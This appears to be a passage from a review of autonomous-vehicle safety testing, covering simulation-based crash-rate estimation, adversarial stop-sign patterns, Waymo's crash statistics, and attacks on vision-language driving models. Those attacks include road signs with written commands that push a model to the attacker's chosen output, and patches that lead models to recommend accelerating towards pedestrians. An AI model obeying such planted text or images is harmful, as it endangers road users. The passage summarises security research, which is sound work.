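When the goal is to estimate a crash rate, the reward is designed to reduce the variance of the estimate. Every crash earns a penalty, which is larger if the crash has a large importance weight. A network that learns from its own runs can therefore improve its reward by no longer causing the crashes that are hardest to weight, which makes the estimated crash rate too low. Feng and colleagues observed this underestimate and avoided it by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time.

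The track tests used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. They took place on a 4-kilometre motorway loop and at Mcity, a mock town at the University of Michigan.

| Test | Tests needed in ordinary traffic | Tests needed in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
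| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Motorway track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Mcity track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The speed-up is the ratio of the numbers of tests needed to reach the same precision as in the 2021 motorway tests, which was a 90 per cent confidence interval within 30 per cent of the estimate. Reaching that precision in ordinary traffic takes about 30 crashes. The ratio does not include the training, which ran on 500 processor cores, and it does not measure whether the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. The university's announcement, Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), gives the saving as 99.99 per cent of test miles, or a factor of 10,000, although its full headline gives a factor of one thousand.

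With the full traffic model, the track tests would still have taken around 10,000 laps, so Feng and colleagues replaced it with a simpler model of how people follow other cars and change lanes. The track speed-ups of more than 100,000 apply to this simpler model, so their larger size does not show that the method works better with a real car.

The car's steering, brakes and delays were real, but the traffic was simulated. A radio link sent the simulated vehicles' positions straight to the driving software, bypassing the cameras and laser scanner.

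In an October 2026 follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a newer version of Autoware. They ran about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, again supplying the positions of other vehicles directly, and estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the human rate. The laps revealed an error that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position. The developers confirmed and fixed the error.

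Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software on the physical track, and this time the car had to rely on its own cameras. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car that turned across the Tesla's path and a dummy child that crossed the road. The Tesla passed all ten tests, but ten passes are weak evidence about rare failures. Even if the tests had been random draws from one situation, a system that failed a quarter of the time would have a 6 per cent chance of passing them all.

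### Choosing a few tests from crash records

If a developer can run only a hundred or so physical tests, the choice of tests matters a great deal. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* assumes that a car which passes one test would probably also pass slightly different ones, and that this margin is smaller for harder tests. The number of tests required then depends on how many of these margins it takes to cover the possible situations. Tests chosen this way can miss failures like the roundabout error, which occurred only when the other vehicle was in a very specific position.

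Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, choose tests from recorded human driving. They started with 55,920 ordinary segments of 15 seconds and 90 crashes, and described each with 48 numbers such as speed and distance to other vehicles. Their method picks 118 cases that are as different from one another as possible, then gives each a weight so that together they match the whole collection. Of the 118 cases, 77 are among the most unusual 1 per cent. If fⱼ is 1 when the system crashes in case j and 0 otherwise, dⱼ is the distance driven and λⱼ is the weight, the estimated crash rate is proportional to

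Σ λⱼ fⱼ / Σ λⱼ dⱼ

Like importance weights, these weights stop a failure in a rare situation from counting as much as one in everyday traffic. Qian and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical system that fails 5 of the 118 cases. Its estimated risk is about one ten-thousandth of a human driver's if those five cases have very small weights, and 13.9 times the human risk if they have large ones.

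The study did not run any driving system through these 118 tests. As a check, Qian and colleagues applied the formula to the human drivers, for whom the answer should be 1. It gave 1.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14. That interval is too wide to distinguish a system twice as safe as a human driver from one twice as dangerous.

Crashes by human drivers may also be a poor guide to how software fails. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) instead used crashes of automated vehicles that companies reported to NHTSA. Parashar and Fan sorted the usable reports into 20 groups. A language model turned one crash from each group into a test scenario, then adjusted the scenario to bring the vehicles closer together.

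The 20 scenarios were run only in a simulator, on the Intelligent Driver Model. The model often hit traffic cones in road works. Only 9 of the reports involved road works, so choosing scenarios by group rather than by frequency revealed a weakness.

The selection of crashes still reflects what the simulator could reproduce. Of 1,911 crashes with a published description, Parashar and Fan kept the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning. In at least one case the description contained nothing useful, and the language model made up a plausible crash. Crash reports can help testers choose what to test, but they don't record how often vehicles got through the same situation safely, so testers cannot calculate a failure probability from them alone.

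### From the simulator to the road

According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a simulator can create false confidence by making driving easier than it is in reality, and it can lead engineers to work on failures that never happen outside the simulation.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) investigated why simulated and real tests differ. They drove a small robot car around indoor tracks with obstacles, then repeated the tests in three ways: entirely in simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, and with the real car receiving real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. Pure simulation underestimated how much the car's behaviour varied. Using the real car with simulated sensor data made its movements more realistic but did not solve the perception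 problems, which affected its driving more. The third method came closest to reproducing the real failures.

If the same holds for full-size cars, the Lincoln tests left out the more important part of the gap between simulation and reality, because they bypassed perception. Liu and colleagues report that crashes on the track resembled those in the simulator, but both tests used the same virtual traffic and gave the software perfect positions. The agreement is therefore mainly evidence that the simulator models the car's mechanics well.

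Engineers at several companies describe similar problems in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). They mention shadows, reflections and lighting, which take a lot of resources to simulate well, and neural networks that behave differently after conversion to run on a vehicle's smaller computer. In the openpilot assessment, Norden and colleagues also changed the software's timing. Openpilot's components normally run at the same time and exchange messages as they finish, but the team made the control components run in a fixed order so that they could repeat each test. The tests would therefore have missed a failure caused by a late message.

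Individual failures carry over from simulation to real driving more easily than failure probabilities do. The roundabout error was a fault in Autoware's code, and the developers could confirm it without knowing how realistic the simulated traffic was. Openpilot's planner would handle an uncertain position badly whatever caused the uncertainty. A failure probability also depends on how often the triggering conditions occur. Warner and colleagues have not compared their truck failures with real driving, so whether they would occur on a road is unknown.

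### When the disturbance model is wrong

Suppose a tester samples correctly from p(x), but disturbances on the road follow another distribution, r(x). The estimate then converges to the failure probability under p. The two probabilities are related by

P(road) = P(estimated) × average of r(x)/p(x) over the failure distribution,

provided that p allows every failure that can occur on the road. More tests do not reduce this error. The ratio r/p matters only where the system fails, which is usually in the tail of the distribution, where testers have the least data.

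For a system that fails when a normal disturbance exceeds some threshold, a standard deviation that is 10 per cent too low has these effects:

| Failure threshold | Estimated probability, standard deviation 1 | True probability, standard deviation 1.1 | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 times |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 times |

The same mistake distorts the estimate more when the failure is rarer. Missing occasional glitches can distort it even more. If one reading in a thousand comes from a bell curve five times as wide, the system with a threshold of 4 fails nearly eight times as often, but a few hundred recorded readings would probably contain no glitches.

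The openpilot estimate depends on such assumptions. Norden and colleagues drew the weather from simple formulas that produce rain in about 42 per cent of the runs. If two thirds of the failures happened in rain, and real drivers met rain a tenth of the time, the estimate would change from one failure in 1,250 miles to one in about 1,850. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate model biases the estimated probability, although the search still finds dangerous situations.

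A tester can make this correction without rerunning the simulator, by replacing p in the importance weights of the stored runs with a different disturbance model and recomputing the estimate. Repeating this for several plausible models shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of model. This works only if the original tests covered the disturbances that the new model makes more likely.

Testers can also compare a traffic model with real crash records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* simulated human traffic at a roundabout and obtained 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 in police records, with a similar mix of crash types and severities. Liu and colleagues obtained 2.93 crashes per million miles for simulated human drivers at Mcity, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. This second match is less impressive than it looks, because their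 method adjusts the simulated drivers' errors to match crash statistics. Both models, like the traffic model of O'Kelly and colleagues, leave open how people behave around an automated car.

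## Physical attack experiments on perception

A tester with a simulator can directly edit a car's camera images or the positions of nearby vehicles, but an attacker on the street usually can only change the scene in front of the camera. A *physical adversarial input* is a real object, such as a sticker, a poster or a printed shirt, with a pattern designed to make a perception model fail.

The distance to the nearest error, discussed earlier, describes a single picture, but a physical pattern has to work in most of the pictures a car takes as it approaches. A stop sign looks eight times as wide from 5 metres as from 40. The viewing angle and the light change too, and printers do not reproduce colours exactly. Designers therefore look for one pattern that works on average over many views, which usually requires a much more visible change than fooling a network on one picture. The method in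 *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) spreads the pattern over a vehicle's whole surface so that it works from more viewpoints than a patch in one place. Distance limits written messages too, and *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that text must be larger to work from farther away.

An attack's success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with a copy of the model can design the pattern by following its gradients. An attacker without a copy can sometimes send pictures to the target and see its answers, or can design the pattern on a substitute model and hope that the target makes the same mistake, which is a *transfer attack*. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well one published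 stop-sign attack transferred. Averaged over distances up to 30 metres, it hid the sign from the model it was designed to fool in 87 per cent of video frames, but from six other models in only 39 per cent.

### Altered stop signs in a full driving loop

A detector that misses a sign in one frame has made a component-level error, which helps an attacker only if the whole car then does something wrong. Few researchers have checked whether this happens. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for such studies and kept 21 of 9,748 search results, though a search that broad also returns many unrelated papers.

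*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured both levels. The researchers printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three published attacks, stood them at the roadside and filmed them from distances of 45 metres down to 4. They ran four object detectors on the videos and recorded how often each found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. A simulated car then approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, ten times for each combination. The simulator supplied the sign's true position but randomly dropped detections at rates taken from the videos. The car used a standard object tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and openpilot's method of speed control.

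The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5 to 71 per cent of frames, averaged over the nine distance ranges. But no attack made the car run the sign at speeds where it reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

The reason is the tracker, which keeps a sign once the detector has found it in several consecutive frames and drops it only after several consecutive misses. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames. If the tracker drops a sign after six consecutive misses, as Apollo's does, the chance of missing it in any given six frames is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million. The tracker therefore had the sign before the car needed to brake.

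The 71 per cent figure also overstates the attack's effect on the detector. The detector, an older one called YOLO v2, never found even the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, so five of the nine distance ranges counted as almost complete successes whatever was on the sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one. The pattern lowered the detection rate only within 10 metres, which is about the distance a car at 25 miles per hour needs to stop.

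The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten runs without a violation at one setting rule out only violation rates above 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The simulator also dropped each detection independently, but real misses tend to cluster, so six misses in a row are more common than the calculation suggests.

The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 20 metres to stop, but one that brakes at 3.4 needs 36. The car that brakes more gently has to detect the sign from farther away, where these attacks work best. When Wang, Luo and colleagues tried the gentler braking, one of the original attacks, which had caused no violations with the harder braking, caused them in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with Autoware's.

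They then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. The new patterns concentrate on the distances that decide whether the car stops, from the farthest point at which the detector can find the sign to the last point at which the car can still brake. These are the results for three detectors, at speeds where the car always stopped for an unaltered sign:

| Detector | Frames missed, original attack | Frames missed, redesigned attack | Runs with a violation, original attack | Runs with a violation, redesigned attack |
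|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71% | 88% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53% | 70% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| YOLO v5 | 41% | 62% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

The redesign raised the share of missed frames by about 18 percentage points, but violations rose from zero to an average of 72 per cent. A small change in the detector's performance can therefore greatly change how the car behaves. The 10 per cent in the last row required a further adjustment to the pattern. All these figures assume a well-prepared attacker who has the detector's internals and knows roughly how the car brakes and tracks objects.

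Some attacks caused collisions without being redesigned. A patterned shirt from an earlier paper, meant to hide the pedestrian wearing it, led to collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs on average, and a redesigned version raised this to 82 per cent. With the original shirt, the car hit the pedestrian in 0 to 20 per cent of runs at 25 miles per hour, depending on the detector, but in 60 to 100 per cent at 35 miles per hour.

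### Tests on four commercial vehicles

A carmaker's own software is a harder target because an attacker can't normally inspect it. Wang, Xie and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2023 study, tested whether published attacks could hide signs from four popular vehicles, which they borrowed or rented from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They presented the results in 2025 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs. The researchers tested each of these five functions against six patterns, one for each combination of three attack methods and two substitute models. They drove past each altered sign three times on a rooftop car park and checked whether the sign appeared on the dashboard.

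Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two hid the sign every time, and both involved the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between models in the papers that introduced the three attacks. Transfer between research models was also a poor guide to transfer to these cars. The method with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, did not work on any car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9 per cent, produced one of the two successes.

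An attacker can try all six patterns on a rented car and use whichever works. One of the five functions was vulnerable to such an attacker, and nothing in the test worked against the other four. The average of 6.67 per cent is therefore far too low an estimate for the vulnerable function.

Three runs per combination are also very few. Three failures rule out only success rates above 63 per cent, and three successes rule out only rates below 37 per cent. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their sample represents at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands. They reported their findings to the manufacturers and did not name the vulnerable car.

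### How remembering a sign changes the odds

The researchers also found that three of the four cars store the locations of signs they detect. They placed a sign in view of a parked car for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. The car treated the sign as present until it had passed that spot. An ordinary object tracker drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

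To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the detector at every moment when it could register the sign. To fake a sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. If there are m such moments and the attack works at each with probability x, independently of the others, then

chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five moments, the results are:

| Chance of fooling the detector at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
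|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to success rates measured at different distances. One attack hid a stop sign in 57 per cent of frames on average, but they estimated that it had a 6.6 per cent chance of hiding the sign from a car with this memory. Another paper had proposed a hiding attack and a faking attack. Against the model they targeted, the hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as the faking attack, but against a car with this memory its estimated chance of success was 45 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for faking.

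The formulas assume that the detector's errors at different moments are independent, which exaggerates the contrast between hiding and faking a sign. If a pattern that fools the detector at one moment always fools it at the next, hiding and faking both succeed with probability x. Real detectors fall between these two cases. The commercial tests covered only hiding, so they do not confirm that faking a sign is easy on those cars.

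Memory also does not explain why most of the attacks failed. The one car without memory resisted all six patterns, and the car with the vulnerable stop-sign function had memory.

Memory makes the test speed important, because an attack has to hide the sign for the whole approach. The cars drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, so they took 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from the starting point, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 miles per hour. Suppose a car has one chance a second to register a sign, and an attack works 90 per cent of the time on each chance. The attack would then hide the sign throughout about 10 per cent of slow approaches and 73 per cent of fast ones. Some of the 28 unsuccessful combinations might therefore work at normal speed.

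### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving systems use a *vision-language model*, a network that takes in images and text and produces text, such as a description of the scene and a recommended action. Because the model can process text that appears in an image, attackers can also try to control it with written commands. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs carrying such commands. The attacker in the study cannot see inside the model but can query it and knows the instructions its operator has given it. The signs produced the output the attacker wanted in 81.8 per cent of tests on DriveLM, a research system that answers questions about a road scene before choosing an action, and in at least 87 per cent of tests on a real robotic vehicle.

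A written command does not always work by itself. In one example, DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but it proceeded when the same word appeared in different colours. Choosing a sign's wording and appearance is therefore also an optimisation problem, even though the result looks like an ordinary sign to a passer-by.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed patterns instead of words on a simulated bus-shelter advertisement and a roadside billboard. They tested three open-source driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. With the pattern in view, the models recommended the attacker's unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames. Without it, they made unsafe recommendations in 3.8 to 6.3 per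 cent. The errors lasted for six to eight frames in a row (three to four seconds), so a filter that removes brief errors would not have caught them.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), the same group tested whether patterns made to attack one of the three models also worked on the others. In the bus-shelter scene, patterns succeeded 72 to 84 per cent of the time on the model they targeted and 58 to 72 per cent on the other two. The pattern made for LeapVAD worked as often on OmniDrive as on LeapVAD. The group's headline transfer rates of 73 to 91 per cent are ratios of these figures, not success rates. The group attributes most of the weakness to the part of each model that processes images. Having several models vote helped only a little, since the attacks still succeeded about 60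 per cent of the time.

These rates can't be fairly compared with the much lower rates on the commercial cars, because the three models are research software, the patterns existed only in a simulator, and the attacker had made about 6,000 queries to design each pattern. The stop-sign attacks also transferred well between research models but mostly failed on commercial cars. Nobody has yet shown whether the patterns for language-based models would do better.

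The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test of transfer, a competition in which 54 teams altered driving images and added text to questions about them. In the first phase, teams attacked a version of DriveLM that they knew about. In the second, half of the score came from a hidden model, later revealed to be Dolphins. The winner of the first phase finished fifth in the second, and the team in eighteenth place rose to second. Success against a known model did not guarantee success against an unknown one, although the second phase also used new scenes.

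The winning score was 76.63, but this doesn't mean that the attack worked 77 per cent of the time. For each question, the score is

(100 − correctness of the answer) × similarity to the original images × 0.99 for every added character

An answer with a correctness of 10, from images with a similarity of 0.9, scores 81. If the team had added 50 characters to the question, the same answer would score 49. This penalty pushed teams towards changing the images, and two of the five leading entries that the report examines added text to them. The signs in *CHAI* also work by putting text in the image.

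Models trained for driving may be somewhat harder to fool. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, altered driving videos using a substitute model. On one set of videos, the attack worked 46 per cent of the time on Dolphins, a model trained for driving, compared with 71 and 84 per cent for two general-purpose models. They measured success by how few words a model's descriptions shared before and after the attack, so a model that described the scene correctly in different words could count as fooled.

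The researchers scored only what these road-driving models said, so their results do not show a car doing anything wrong. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) had NVIDIA's Alpamayo models drive in a simulator where each action affects the next camera images. These models explain their reasoning and plan a path. The researchers changed only the text commands, by scrambling words, changing capitals or adding typing errors. The car strayed well off its normal course in 72 per cent of runs with the first Alpamayo model and 48 per cent with its successor.

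These driving tests used text errors drawn at random at each step, without searching for the worst ones. The result is closer to a failure rate in random noise than to the success rate of a deliberate attack, and a determined attacker might do better. Part of the weakness is easy to repair. A simple program that corrects spelling and capitals would not stop a misleading sign, but in separate tests without the driving loop it roughly halved the success rate of attacks on the first model's reasoning, from 84 to 43 per cent.

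The studies differ so much in what they call success that their percentages are not comparable:

| Study | What changed | What counted as success | Full driving loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Printed stop signs, filmed on a road | The simulated car ran the sign | Yes, in simulation |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Printed signs in front of real cars | The dashboard did not show the sign | No |
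| Burbano and colleagues, DriveLM tests | Readable signs | The model gave the attacker's chosen output | No |
| Fernandez and colleagues, both papers | Simulated advertisements | The model recommended an unsafe action | No, although both papers use the term |
| Zhang, Jing and colleagues | Image files and questions | The answers were wrong and the changes small | No |
| Bin Jahlan and colleagues | Video files | The description used different words | No |
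| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Text commands | The simulated car strayed off course | Yes, in simulation |

### From attack success to risk on the road

The experiments are most useful as evidence that a weakness exists, and as in falsification, one confirmed failure is enough to show this. If a pattern hides a stop sign from a commercial car in three runs out of three, the manufacturer has a weakness to repair, however rarely anyone would use the pattern.

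An unsuccessful attack proves much less than a successful one, because another attack may succeed. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested driving software that plans a path directly from camera images. Printed-style patches lowered one planner's score by at most 3.3 per cent, but changes to the image files degraded the same planner substantially. Its apparent resistance came from the limits on what a patch can do. Similarly, the violation rate in the stop-sign attacks rose from zero to 72 per cent once the attack designers accounted for braking and tracking.

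Neither kind of result is a risk estimate. A success rate is the chance that an attack works if someone carries it out, and the chance of a crash at a stop sign because of an attack is

P(the sign has an attack pattern) × P(the car runs the sign, given the pattern) × P(a crash, given that the car runs the sign)

Suppose one stop sign in a million had such a pattern, the pattern worked 70 per cent of the time, and one car in a hundred that ran the sign had a crash. The chance of a crash would be 7 in a billion per approach. The 2023 simulation estimates only how often the pattern works, for one simulated car and a well-prepared attacker. The commercial tests do not quite measure this, because a missing dashboard symbol does not show what the car or its driver would have done.

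The first factor is the most uncertain. If the true figure were one sign in a billion, the risk would be a thousand times lower, and better experiments would not reveal this. The figure can also change quickly, for example if someone publishes a pattern that works on a popular car. Estimating it requires records of what people do to vehicles on the road, including interference with robotaxis.

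## Records of vehicles in service: crash statistics and case reports

The largest record of driverless cars in ordinary traffic comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026. That is about 200 times as far as Google's test fleet had driven by 2016. The cars drove these miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

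Judging a crash rate from these miles requires a human rate for comparison, and much of the dispute over the figures is about how to choose that human rate.

### What 271 million miles show

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, excluding motorways. It counts crashes in which anything makes contact with the Waymo car, whoever is at fault.

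| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% lower | 79 to 85% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% lower | 77 to 85% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% lower | 85 to 99% lower |

The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human rate as exact and allow only for chance in Waymo's count. Even the last row has enough events to show a large difference, because 3 is so far below 58. But three crashes are too few to measure the rate precisely, and the long-run average for this distance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes.

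The improvement varies a great deal between types of injury crash:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are now rear-end collisions, and in many of them the Waymo car was probably in front. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied an earlier period and found that Waymo cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Some rarer types of crash have happened too few times to show whether Waymo differs from human drivers. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared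 with 13 expected at the human rate, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Waymo does not judge deaths as a separate outcome. Its cars have now driven about 271 million miles, and 272 million miles without a death would be enough to show a death rate no higher than the US rate for 2025. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another of the stopped cars died. At the national rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have one death or none about a fifth of the time.

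Nobody blames the Waymo car for that crash, so it is debatable whether to count it. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, warns against saying "no fatal crashes" when the truth is "no at-fault fatal crashes". If a company leaves out crashes that other people caused, a fair comparison with human drivers must also leave out crashes those drivers didn't cause, and police data rarely allow that.

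The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a service that runs in a few cities. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. In the 50 largest urban areas, surface streets have 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of motorways.

Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is useful evidence about the kinds of crash that kill people now, but it cannot include a fatal crash of a kind that only software would cause.

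### Building a fair human baseline

NHTSA makes companies report their automated vehicles' crashes under a rule called the Standing General Order. Until 2025 the rule covered almost any contact. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers don't report about 60 per cent of property-damage crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Comparing raw counts would therefore make robotaxis look far more dangerous than they are.

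To allow for this, Waymo raises the human injury rate to include the missing 32 per cent. That figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. But even without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or the vehicles in them. An average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A company that counts its own cars' crashes has to compare them with the second rate. If it used the first, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look twice as dangerous in this example.

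*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison and also matches the hours of driving. It combines county crash records with hourly traffic volumes and applies the result to 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crashed two to six times as often as they did on average. The share of miles driven overnight is four times as large for Waymo as for human drivers. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population.

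Against that baseline, Waymo's rate was 82 per cent lower for injury crashes (95 per cent confidence interval 77 to 88), 86 per cent lower for airbag crashes (80 to 93) and 90 per cent lower for serious or fatal injuries (78 to 100). When Scanlon and colleagues split the day into periods, only some had enough serious crashes to show a difference.

An outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues at the Institute used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, a period in which Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. Two of the three reviewers had to agree. They judged 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles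 to be reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of the crashes in that group involved driverless Waymo cars.

That put Waymo's rate, which still relied on the company's own mileage figures, 68 per cent below the human one. Deciding which crashes were reportable is subjective, but the three researchers would have had to dismiss about 136 reportable crashes by mistake to erase the difference.

The city results differ more. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. The rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher, on a small sample. Waymo's own page shows its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90 per cent, in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35 per cent figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes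 count as reportable.

The human baseline probably explains part of the gap too. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Those districts are often dense and dangerous, so the weighting raises the human crash rate. The two sources also cover different years and different kinds of crash, so neither figure disproves the other.

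These results do not apply to other companies. The federal rule requires crash reports but not mileage, and in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that only one company, their own, had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. This method works for every company that files reports, but it cannot show how often a company's cars crash.

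### Objections and replies

In October 2023, Koopman told San Francisco officials that proving safety would take more than 100 million miles (*Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, 2023). At the time, each company had driven about 5 million miles in the city. Waymo has since passed 100 million miles. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman acknowledges that Waymo's statistics have improved but still finds some of the assumptions too aggressive. The debate is now more about what the miles represent than how many there are.

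The miles in Waymo's crash statistics were driven by many versions of its software. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, that researchers have long pooled data from different versions of safety equipment such as automatic braking, and that it tests each release separately before using it. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the past effect of the service, but it can hide a bad update. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would need about 13 million miles to have a good chance of noticing from the crash count, and it drives millions of miles a week. If the update doubled only the rate of serious injuries, Waymo would need about 800 million miles. Evidence that a new release doesn't increase the worst outcomes therefore has to come from tests before release rather than from the road record.

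New cities raise a similar difficulty. None of the cities in the count gets much snow. In Atlanta, Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which its page lists as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers there would be expected to have only about two over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would still have a 15 per cent chance of having none. Waymo argues that good results in one city after another build confidence in its process for approving releases. That is reasonable, but the process has not yet been tested at scale in a northern winter.

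Critics also object that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. More than half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided, 189 out of 359, fell between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when impaired driving is most common. Waymo answers that its cars replace the whole mix of human drivers, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober and attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles, found that injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 per cent lower than for recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, but how much of it would remain against sober drivers is still unknown.

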